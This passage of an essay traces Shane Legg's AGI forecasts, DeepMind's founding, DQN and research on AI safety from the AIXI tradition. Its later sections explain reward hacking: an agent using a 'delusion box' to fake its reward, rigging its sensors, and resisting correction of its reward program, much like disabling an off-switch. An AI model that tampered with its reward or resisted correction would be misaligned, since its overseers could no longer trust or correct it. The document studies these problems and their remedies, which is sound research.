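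Training makes the reconstructions more like the real images. If a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for 60 per cent of the real images but only 40 per cent of the reconstructions, their connection is too weak, so training raises its weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the increase is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02. Once the first layer has learnt, its hidden units provide the data for a second layer, and so on. The first layer might detect edges, and the second corners made of edges.

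A neural network applies the same simple arithmetic to a huge number of weights, which suits graphics cards because they do many calculations at once. Legg had read a paper reporting that graphics cards trained large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. He told a commenter that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its speed, so a core running at a tenth of the speed uses a hundredth of the energy. One hundred slow cores therefore use as much energy as one fast core but do ten times as much work, if the task divides well among them. Neurons are also slow and numerous, and Legg thought graphics cards were becoming more like the brain.

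Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore", and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He thought extra power would still help people search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected in the comments that Legg was 90 per cent confident in a narrow range of dates, 2018 to 2036. Shulman said that to justify this, Legg would need a good explanation of why other people with similar knowledge disagreed, such as Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, but he dismissed cognitive science as shaky and almost like philosophy. He said that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing, and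 that those he had asked roughly agreed with him. Their agreement isn't strong support, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to study all three, and Legg admitted that there was probably a selection bias.

### Which influences mattered?

Legg wrote most of his thesis at IDSIA, one of the world's leading centres for recurrent networks. His co-advisor there, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had co-invented the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, in the 1990s. Alex Graves trained LSTMs to recognise speech and handwriting. In his acknowledgements, Legg said his research had benefited from talking to both of them, and he thanked Daan Wierstra, who also worked on recurrent networks, for helping check the text. The five years of progress that Legg mentioned to Despres roughly match his time at IDSIA.

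Schmidhuber also had a reason to work on both universal theories and neural networks. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he explains that a universal problem solver based on searching for proofs has a fixed time overhead. The overhead is insignificant on large enough problems but matters for many of the smaller problems of everyday life, so his group worked on recurrent networks too. A student at IDSIA could therefore admire AIXI and still expect practical results to come from networks.

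However, IDSIA doesn't fully explain the December 2009 post. Legg didn't include LSTMs among the methods that might replace the cortex, and when a commenter asked for reading he recommended papers by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Gatsby is a more likely source of that emphasis, since Hinton had been its founding director.

Legg wrote in 2009 that what he had learnt about the brain was one of his biggest influences that year, and this account is better evidence than his later recollections. People had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and the discovery that the brain uses it suggested that they were wrong. He thought each hint like this greatly narrowed the range of designs to consider. If a designer faces ten yes-or-no choices, there are 1,024 possible designs, and settling five of the choices leaves only 32. In March 2010 he was still arguing, at a seminar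 in Oxford, that the brain's architecture offered useful insights for AGI design, according to the abstract in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010).

Neuroscience may have strengthened views that Legg already held. AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, and he had published on temporal-difference learning before he went to Gatsby.

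The hardware argument is older. Legg told Patel that reading Kurzweil in about 2001 had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use both at that scale would become more and more valuable, so he thought people would probably find some. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This is a good reason to expect some kind of large-scale learning, but not necessarily neural networks. Legg had believed it for about seven years when he wrote a thesis that gave networks no special priority. By the end of 2009 he also knew that one kind of network ran 100 times faster on cheap hardware.

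Even then the bet was tentative. In *The Teenies*, his predictions for the 2010s, Legg expected more data, faster computers and better algorithms to make machine learning grow, but he didn't mention neural networks. He also predicted that the market for graphics cards would collapse because the cards would become more powerful than consumers wanted. On 15 January 2010 he softened this prediction, mainly because 3D and higher resolutions might keep gamers buying. He evidently didn't expect neural networks to become a major reason to buy graphics chips, as they later did.

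The influence of AIXI is the hardest to judge. In 2023, Patel pointed out that Legg's thesis had discussed testing a machine's intelligence by having it fill in missing text, which is close to how developers train language models. He asked whether this had seemed an especially promising training goal at the time. Legg said that what had happened was "very aligned" with his thesis, since AIXI also builds an agent on top of a good sequence predictor. The design he sketched in 2009 has similar parts, with a network that models the world and a reinforcement learning system that uses the model. He was still thinking about AIXI then, since his Halloween talk, five weeks before the post, covered both MC-AIXI and restricted Boltzmann machines.

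But Legg was telling Patel how things turned out, not why he had favoured networks in 2009. Neither the 2009 post nor his replies to comments mention AIXI, and neuroscientists had reached their own account of reward and the cortex without it. At most, the documents support the claim that AIXI got him used to treating prediction as a separate part of an agent, one that a network could supply without changing the rest. IDSIA, Gatsby and graphics cards gave him more specific reasons to think that a network could do the job.

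### How the forecasts have held up

Within a few years, researchers had replaced deep belief networks with deep networks trained directly rather than one layer at a time. Legg's broader guess about the cortex did better. In 2023 he told Patel that a language model's weights were like the synapses in the cortex, and that the text it was currently reading was like working memory. Models still lacked anything like the hippocampus, which quickly stores specific events, and he expected that adding one would require a new architecture.

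On 31 December 2011 Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt rather than programmed. By the end of 2019 researchers had built learnt versions of each ability, but no single system clearly had all of them. Gato, a DeepMind network from 2022, came close. It could handle images, text and physical actions, but not sound.

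The table lists Legg's forecasts for AGI itself.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90 per cent range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011 interview | 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028, 90 per cent by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Most likely year 2025, average 2028 |
| February 2022 | 50 per cent by around 2030 |
| October 2023 | 50 per cent by 2028 |
| December 2025 | 50 per cent for "minimal AGI" by 2028 |

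The 2022 figure comes from a DeepMind podcast excerpted in *DeepMind* (2022), in which Legg said he had always felt the odds were about even for "somewhere around 2030-ish".

In December 2025, Legg explained what he now meant by AGI in an interview with Hannah Fry for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He said a minimal AGI can do the cognitive things people can typically do, while a full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including inventing new theories in physics or composing great symphonies. To test for minimal AGI, he would first give a system thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known. If it passed them all, a team with access to its inner workings would spend a few months looking for any ordinary cognitive task it failed.

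Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it could take one year or five. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* adds that he expected full AGI three to six years after that. He thought existing systems were still poor at visual reasoning and at learning new skills over a long period. For example, they might misjudge which of two cars is bigger when one is further away.

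The year Legg thought most likely for AGI has passed without it. That doesn't refute his forecast, because even the most likely year can be unlikely. In December 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. Its peak is at e^(μ − σ²) and its average at e^(μ + σ²/2). If the curve starts at the end of 2011, the peak is about 13 years away and the average about 16, which gives σ ≈ 0.37 and an even chance of AGI by about 2027. The chance of AGI by the end of 2025 was only about 40 per cent.

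But a forecast of even odds by 2028 is a stronger claim in 2026 than it was in 2011, because most of the time has gone. Given that AGI hadn't arrived by September 2026, Legg's 2011 curve gives only about a 30 per cent chance of it arriving by the end of 2028. He still says 50 per cent, so either he has become more optimistic about the next few years or minimal AGI is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

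Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has moved his AGI forecast closer to Legg's. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously.

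## How much of this outlook went into founding DeepMind?

Of DeepMind's three founders, only Legg came from the AIXI tradition. There is good evidence that he helped find the first investors and got colleagues to talk about AGI risk. AIXI's influence on the research is harder to show, because Demis Hassabis had his own reasons for building programs that learn and testing them on games.

The fullest account of the company is *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby (2026). The Wire reports that Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours and to over a hundred people inside and outside DeepMind. A biography based on these interviews may well give Hassabis's ideas more prominence than Legg's.

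### Three founders with different aims

Hassabis was a chess master at 13 and a professional games programmer at 17. After studying at Cambridge, he founded the games studio Elixir and set out to make a political simulation with about a million individual citizens. The game Elixir released in 2003 was far smaller, and the studio closed in 2005. According to a *Book Review* of the biography on the blog Millicosm, years of writing rules for game characters had convinced Hassabis that such rules would never lead to powerful AI. He went back to university to study the brain instead.

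Hassabis's best-known research was on the hippocampus. People with damage to it have trouble remembering events, and he and his colleagues found that they also struggle to imagine new ones. This suggested that the brain uses some of the same machinery to recall the past and imagine the future. An agent that imagines the results of possible actions before choosing one somewhat resembles AIXI, but Hassabis came to the idea by studying patients.

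When Hassabis met Legg at University College London in 2009, both men already wanted to build AGI and thought the brain was a useful guide. Legg had a formal definition of intelligence. He also knew people who took AGI seriously, including Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky, and the Millicosm review describes him as Hassabis's link to them.

A *Book review* on LessWrong quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but shared its assumption that a single project had the best chance of producing safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working on superintelligence at a secluded research centre, much like the Manhattan Project. Legg had criticised this kind of plan in 2009 and proposed funding several teams instead. In favouring a single project, DeepMind began closer to Yudkowsky's strategy than to Legg's, although its founders never planned to prove their system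 safe before building it.

Mustafa Suleyman had no technical training. He had helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and had worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. The Millicosm reviewer says he never believed in superintelligence as Legg and Hassabis did. Legg talked about radically longer lives and Hassabis about solving scientific problems, while Suleyman talked to nurses and found that they needed better pagers. But he did worry about AI, and the LessWrong reviewer thinks he consistently concentrated on some of its medium to large risks, such as lost tax revenue if many people lose their jobs.

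### The summit and the first investors

Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, in San Francisco in August 2010. Legg talked about universal measures of intelligence, and Hassabis talked about combining neuroscience with machine learning to build AGI.

According to the Millicosm reviewer, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a technology investor and one of the Institute's main donors. Thiel became DeepMind's first major backer. If this second-hand account is right, the Institute's circle helped fund one of the companies that made deep learning famous, two years after Yudkowsky wrote scornfully about neural networks.

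The founders pitched the company as an attempt to build AGI. Hassabis still describes the plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else," according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Few investors would have taken this seriously in 2010, and the LessWrong reviewer says that Thiel was comfortable with it partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012, Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he declined to invest more. The reviewer finds it bizarre that he thought it too mainstream in 2012. But the neural network AlexNet had won a major image-recognition contest that autumn, and large companies were starting to compete for people who could build such networks.

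Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funded research on AI risk, was another early investor, and Elon Musk bought a small stake. AIXI may have indirectly helped the fundraising, because Legg's work on it had made him known to the people who ran the summit. Nothing suggests Thiel invested because of the theory itself.

### An IQ test for programs

Legg kept working on universal intelligence after he founded the company. In 2011 he and Joel Veness, who had built the AIXI program that played Pac-Man, turned the definition into a test that a computer could run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

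No computer can calculate the original score exactly, so Legg and Veness estimated it by random sampling. Each environment is a program, which they generated by picking commands at random from a programming language with a handful of one-character commands. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the sampling already applies the right weights and the test only has to average the agent's rewards. Each program has a limited time to respond, in case it would never stop.

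The score becomes more precise as the agent is tested in more environments. Suppose an agent's average reward has a standard deviation of 50 points across environments. After 100 environments, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × 50 / √100, or 10 points. After 10,000 environments it is about 1 point, which would be enough to tell two fairly similar agents apart.

Legg and Veness tried the AIQ test on several agents, including a random one, some simple reinforcement learners and the AIXI approximation. More sophisticated learners generally scored higher. But the ranking still depends on the reference machine, which here is the programming language. Also, most programs made of random commands are trivial, and one as interesting as a video game is extremely unlikely to appear, so a high AIQ is little evidence that an agent could handle a video game.

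### Why Atari?

In his 2011 interview, Legg said one sign that human-level AI was getting close would be a machine that could learn "a really wide range of games from perceptual stream input and output" and transfer its understanding from one game to another. This sounds like universal intelligence with human-made games in place of random programs. But DeepMind already existed by then, so Legg may have been describing the company's plans rather than an idea from his thesis.

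Hassabis would probably have chosen games anyway. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that in DeepMind's early days they were "the perfect proving ground for testing out algorithmic ideas". Games have a built-in score, run much faster than real life and can be replayed millions of times without hurting anybody.

The test DeepMind used came from the University of Alberta. Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Veness and Michael Bowling had built the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. The program receives the picture on the screen and any change in the score, then chooses one of up to 18 joystick actions. In their 2013 paper, Bellemare and colleagues developed their methods on five games, then used fifty others to test whether the methods worked on games they hadn't been tuned for.

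The theory's influence on DeepMind's work is easiest to document here. "The Arcade Learning Environment" opens by citing Hutter's book and Legg's thesis, among other attempts to formalise general competence. Veness, a co-author, had worked on AIXI with Hutter, and he and the lead author, Bellemare, both later joined DeepMind.

### How the Atari agent learnt

Volodymyr Mnih and six DeepMind colleagues presented the agent usually called DQN (deep Q-network) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013).

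The agent shrinks the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and feeds the last four frames into a neural network. It needs more than one frame because a still picture of a ball doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The network's first layer slides 16 small filters across the picture to detect simple patterns, and its second layer uses 32 filters to detect combinations of them. A layer of 256 units combines the results. The network then produces one number for each possible action, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest number.

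After each move, the agent calculates a target from the reward r and the next situation s′:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the next possible actions, a′, and γ is the discount factor. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce (y − Q(s, a))². Suppose the network's estimate for a move is 2.0, the move earns a reward of 1, and the best next action has a value of 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training nudges the estimate up from 2.0.

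This is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989 and which is related to the temporal-difference method in Legg's thesis. Legg had tested his method with a table, but no table could hold every possible Atari screen. A network can apply what it learns from one screen to others that look similar.

Successive screens are nearly identical, which makes training unstable, so DQN stored its most recent million steps and learnt from random batches of 32. The Wire says that Hassabis's studies of memory and imagination "became the foundation for machine learning algorithms". This probably refers to the replay of stored experience, which DeepMind's researchers compared to activity in the hippocampus. But Long-Ji Lin had used the technique in reinforcement learning in the early 1990s, so it didn't depend on Hassabis's discoveries.

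Mnih and colleagues trained the agent on seven games. The table shows its average scores alongside those of a human expert who had practiced each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
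| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It fell furthest short of the expert at games that seemed to need a longer-term strategy.

In 2015 a larger group, including Legg, Veness and Hassabis, published an improved version in *Nature*. It had a bigger network and used an older copy of the network to calculate the targets, so that they didn't shift with every update. The group trained it on 49 games for about 38 days of playing time each. It outscored the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them, and on 29 it reached at least three quarters of a professional games tester's score. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a skull before getting any reward. A player making random moves almost never does all three.

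### Was DQN an approximation of AIXI?

DeepMind's tests of DQN fit Legg's definition of intelligence because success meant collecting reward in many environments rather than excelling at one game. The researchers didn't give the program the rules, and they used the same network design and settings for every game.

The details of the test were different, however. Each game counted equally regardless of its complexity, and people had designed them all as entertainment. DQN also needed a new network for each game, so it couldn't transfer anything from Breakout to Pong and met only part of Legg's milestone. Mnih and colleagues even changed what counted as success during training by replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scores. In Space Invaders, a ship worth 200 points then counted the same as an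 alien worth 5.

DQN works very differently from AIXI. AIXI predicts what each action will lead to and plans ahead. DQN doesn't predict the next screen, but estimates each action's value directly from the current one, so it lacks the predictive half of AIXI that Legg later connected with language models. AIXI also explores when it expects the information to be useful, whereas DQN explores by moving at random some of the time, which explains its score in Montezuma's Revenge.

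All of DQN's main parts existed outside the AIXI tradition. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro had used temporal-difference learning to train a neural network to play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans. Mnih had studied with Geoffrey Hinton, and his co-author Koray Kavukcuoglu with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning. David Silver had worked with Hassabis at Elixir before taking a doctorate in reinforcement learning at Alberta under Richard Sutton. Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves came from Legg's old institute, IDSIA, but they were experts in neural networks.

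Some DeepMind researchers did try a method closer to AIXI. In *Compress and Control* (2014), Veness, Bellemare, Hutter and two colleagues showed how to use any data-compression program to estimate future reward, and applied the method to Atari games. It played some of them well, but DeepMind's later game-playing programs built on DQN and on Silver's work on Go.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did plan ahead, by combining neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Veness had used the same search method in his AIXI program, but Silver had worked on tree search for Go before he joined DeepMind. Legg told Patel that AlphaGo found its famous move 37 by searching, since its initial estimate was that a human would be unlikely to play it. He thought language models would likewise need search to go beyond their training data. He also said that AlphaFold, which predicts the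 shapes of proteins, was probably not on the path to AGI. Much of DeepMind's most famous work came from Hassabis's interest in science and had little to do with Legg's theory.

### Safety as a condition of sale

Legg's influence is clearer in how DeepMind talked about risk. He told TIME that he often raised the dangers of AGI with job applicants to "see how they react to it", because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted to know whether they could think beyond the current state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. By 2023 he had also started an internal group for people interested in AGI, with about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the staff.

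This didn't immediately produce much safety research. Legg told Patel that DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group, but its first safety hire came about three years after the founding. One difficulty was that few researchers expected AGI at all. Legg recalled in ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* that researchers would tell him AGI was a hundred years away and ask why they should work on it now.

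Safety also came up when DeepMind was for sale. By 2013 the company needed more money than its investors would provide, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. Musk and Facebook both wanted to buy it, and Facebook offered more than Google. According to the LessWrong reviewer, Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

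As part of the deal with Google, the founders asked for a board to oversee the ethics and safety of their technology, and Suleyman pressed hardest for it. Such a board is meant to stop powerful people from misusing AI, a danger Legg had raised in his thesis when he wrote that power amplifies intention. But Suleyman could want one without accepting any claims about utility maximizers or superintelligence.

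The board achieved very little. Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman were among those who attended its 2015 meeting at SpaceX. Mallaby writes that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. Both men were among the backers of OpenAI, a rival founded that December. DeepMind then spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that Google had refused. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The Millicosm reviewer says that no oversight committee exists today and that Google DeepMind sells military technology to the government.

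Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). The sale to Google had given the founders the computers they wanted, but they couldn't make Google keep the safeguards that were supposed to be part of the deal.

Legg grew more optimistic about the technical problem. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70 per cent chance that he and others would solve it by 2028. He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting an AI to understand human values, and that many pessimists hadn't changed their minds in response.

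### Is reward enough?

DeepMind's boldest statement about reward came from Silver and Sutton's side of the company. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from taking them, so it needs no separate reward for seeing or remembering. They suggested that a good enough reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment might similarly develop general intelligence from a simple reward.

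Legg didn't co-write "Reward is enough", and its claim differs from his. Legg and Hutter used reward to measure intelligence, and their measure was general because it covered a huge range of environments. Silver and colleagues proposed a way to produce intelligence, and thought that a single sufficiently complicated environment could make it general.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected that a single number can't properly represent conflicting goals. Suppose a household robot gets 1 point for each room it cleans and loses 10 for each vase it breaks. It will break a vase whenever that lets it clean 11 more rooms. If the owner raises the penalty, the robot will still trade vases for rooms, only at a different fixed rate. Vamplew and colleagues wanted agents that keep their goals separate, partly because they thought this would be safer.

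David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved another limitation in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which is that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

A simple case is a robot that alternates between two rooms, each with a left door and a right door. Its owner wants it to use the same side in both rooms but doesn't care which. The rewards for left and right are a and b in one room, and c and d in the other. The behaviours the owner wants earn a + c and b + d, while the mixed ones earn a + d and b + c. Each pair of totals adds up to a + b + c + d, so the two behaviours the owner wants can't both earn more than the two mixed ones.

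Universal intelligence avoids this problem because it lets rewards depend on the whole history. An environment could give the robot a point whenever it uses the same side as last time. Vamplew's objection still applies, since the agent receives only one number at each step.

Current practice also gives reason to doubt that reward is the best place to start. Developers of today's leading language models first train a network to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. AIXI also starts from a predictor, so modern systems resemble AIXI more than DQN did, although DeepMind built DQN only five years after Legg's thesis.

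### From all environments to human tasks

Legg has moved away from his original definition of intelligence. He told Patel that working on it had made clear to him that intelligence means performing well at many different tasks. But the choice of reference machine was still unsolved, and he now thought human intelligence was the most natural standard. People know it is possible and has changed the world, and a machine that matched it would transform the economy. He suggested that one could choose a reference machine that gives more weight to environments like those people live in.

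This gives up the theory's claim to be neutral between environments, and it fits his test for minimal AGI, which uses only human tasks.

In 2023 Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which rates systems by how well they perform and how general they are. Its six performance levels run from no AI to superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert as well as the top 10 per cent, and a virtuoso as well as the top 1 per cent, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Because generality is rated separately, a chess program can be superhuman at one narrow task without being an AGI. According to ITPro Today, Legg said in 2024 that models had reached the expert level only on narrow tasks. The scheme ignores how a system works inside, as universal intelligence did, but it no longer mentions reward.

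Google DeepMind now defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to CNA. Hassabis would test for this by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system could pass Legg's test for minimal AGI and fail this one, since most people couldn't have discovered general relativity.

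Human performance is less useful for comparing machines that already outperform everyone at everything. The universal intelligence scale extends beyond human performance, up to AIXI. Legg and Hutter returned to AIXI in *From AGI to ASI*, which considers what might come after human-level machines.

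## What did researchers from the AIXI tradition do about the safety of neural networks?

Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and Laurent Orseau wrote about AIXI before they worked on neural networks at DeepMind. Leike and Everitt did their doctorates under Hutter at the Australian National University, and Orseau was a researcher in Paris. The problem they brought with them from the theory was that an agent that maximises reward has a reason to fake that reward.

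### Why a reward maximizer would cheat

Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument. According to an article on LessWrong, he thought AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users couldn't rely on rewards to train it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out when an agent would do this. They imagined a "delusion box", any device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it.

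Suppose the agent has two options. It can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 on every turn, or it can do its task and earn an average reward of r̄, which is less than 1. It isn't certain that the box exists, and gives this a probability of P. Using the box is worth at least P. Doing the task is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

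P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of the box values it at 0.90 or more and the task at no more than 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82. If honest work earns 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.56, so an agent with poor prospects may cheat sooner.

Ring and Orseau applied the same reasoning to agents with other aims. An agent that wants to observe a goal being achieved can show itself fake observations, and one that wants to predict its inputs correctly can feed itself monotonous inputs. But an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it can only learn from the box what it put there. All these agents are maximizers, so the problem comes from what they maximize.

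The agent becomes more worrying if the environment can alter its program. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argued that the best reward maximizer would behave just like an agent that cares only about survival. The reward maximizer already gives itself the highest possible reward, so it can lose reward only if something changes its program. It therefore has the same reason to protect itself as the paperclip machine that disables its off-switch.

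Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments aren't complete proofs. The arguments also assume that the agent has explored enough to know about the box and can plan to use it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents related to AIXI, includes one that takes over its own reward signal in this way.

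### Two attempts at a remedy

An agent with a utility function over states of the world wouldn't gain by fooling its sensors, but somebody has to write that function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that writing it is especially hard if the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers can't read. ("Wireheading" means taking direct control of one's own reward.) Everitt and Hutter proposed that the agent treat reward as evidence about what people want, and try to maximize the utility function that the evidence supports.

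This doesn't work by itself, because the agent can fake the evidence. In their example, a chess program assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to it being worth +1. An unfinished game is worth 0 either way. If the program loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, the report rules out the first possibility. The program then treats losing as what people wanted, and gives the plan a value of 1.

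Everitt and Hutter therefore allowed only actions that pass a test. The agent predicts what reward it will observe after an action, then checks this against its beliefs about what people want. If it rigs the sensor, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but it assigns only a one-third chance that losing deserves 1. The two don't match, so rigging the sensor fails the test. Without the rigged sensor, losing has a value of (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent avoids losing.

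The test still lets the agent learn. You can learn that there is milk in the fridge by opening the door, but deciding to open it shouldn't make you more confident that there is any.

In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with a rigged sensor, while under most settings the new agent had only honest states to choose from. The proof covers an agent that takes a single action, and the agent needs two sets of beliefs that agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor. Designers could run the test without reading a network's internal state, but they would have to build the agent around these explicit beliefs, which the usual training doesn't give a network.

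Everitt and Hutter were both at DeepMind by the time they and their colleagues returned to the subject in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They distinguished tampering with the program that calculates the reward from tampering with the information that program receives. A self-driving car would be tampering with the information if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

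One remedy for tampering with the reward function is an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function. Suppose a robot gets a point for each diamond it delivers, but could change its program to award itself 100 points for nothing. Under the current program, delivering two diamonds earns 2 points and tampering earns 0, so the robot fetches the diamonds. But such a robot may resist its owner's attempts to correct the program, because a corrected robot would pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues propose a robot that plans as if its future self will keep the current goal, so it has no incentive to block a correction.

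For the faulty GPS, they considered calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about its location rather than from its raw inputs. This requires the reward function to interpret those beliefs correctly. When the beliefs are the internal state of a neural network, somebody has to work out what that state means.

Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams of what affects what in each design. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to its reward. Researchers can therefore use the diagrams to rule out an incentive, but not to show that one exists. The results hold no matter how capable the agent becomes, as long as the diagram is right and the agent pursues the objective its designers gave it.

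### Learning from human preferences

Leike had shown in his doctoral work how badly AIXI can behave with the wrong reference machine. A year after finishing it, he co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) with researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei. They worked with neural networks and paid contractors, and wanted to train agents for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip.

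A person watches two clips of the agent, each lasting one or two seconds, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model predicts a reward for every moment of each clip. If the predictions add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the clip with R₁ is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, this gives a probability of about 0.73 that the person prefers the first clip. A difference in chess ratings corresponds to a probability of winning in much the same way. If the person prefers the clip with a total of 1, training changes the reward model's weights to narrow or reverse the gap. Meanwhile, a separate network learns to earn the rewards that the model predicts, and new clips are taken from that network's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people mainly about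 pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but stuck on the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learnt in under an hour of human time |
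| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Succeeded much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the robot tasks and Atari games each needed between half an hour and five hours of human work. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the last three tasks and two of the robot tasks.

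The agents could still exploit mistakes in the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learnt to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. New comparisons during training prevented this, because people could correct the model's mistakes as the agent found them.

AIXI contributed little to the method itself. The formula for preferences dates from 1952, and other researchers had already trained simpler agents from comparisons. But like AIXI, the method separates goals from the means of achieving them, so Christiano and colleagues could replace the reward without redesigning the agent.

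### Small worlds with hidden scores

Leike, Everitt, Orseau and Legg were four of the eight DeepMind researchers who built a set of safety tests later in 2017, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each test is a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent receives a reward, while a score hidden from the agent measures how well it does what the researchers want. In some tests the reward and the score differ, and in others they are the same but something makes the task harder.

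They trained two kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on each test. Rainbow is a descendant of DQN, the program that played Atari games, and A2C learns from the results of its current behavior.

| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
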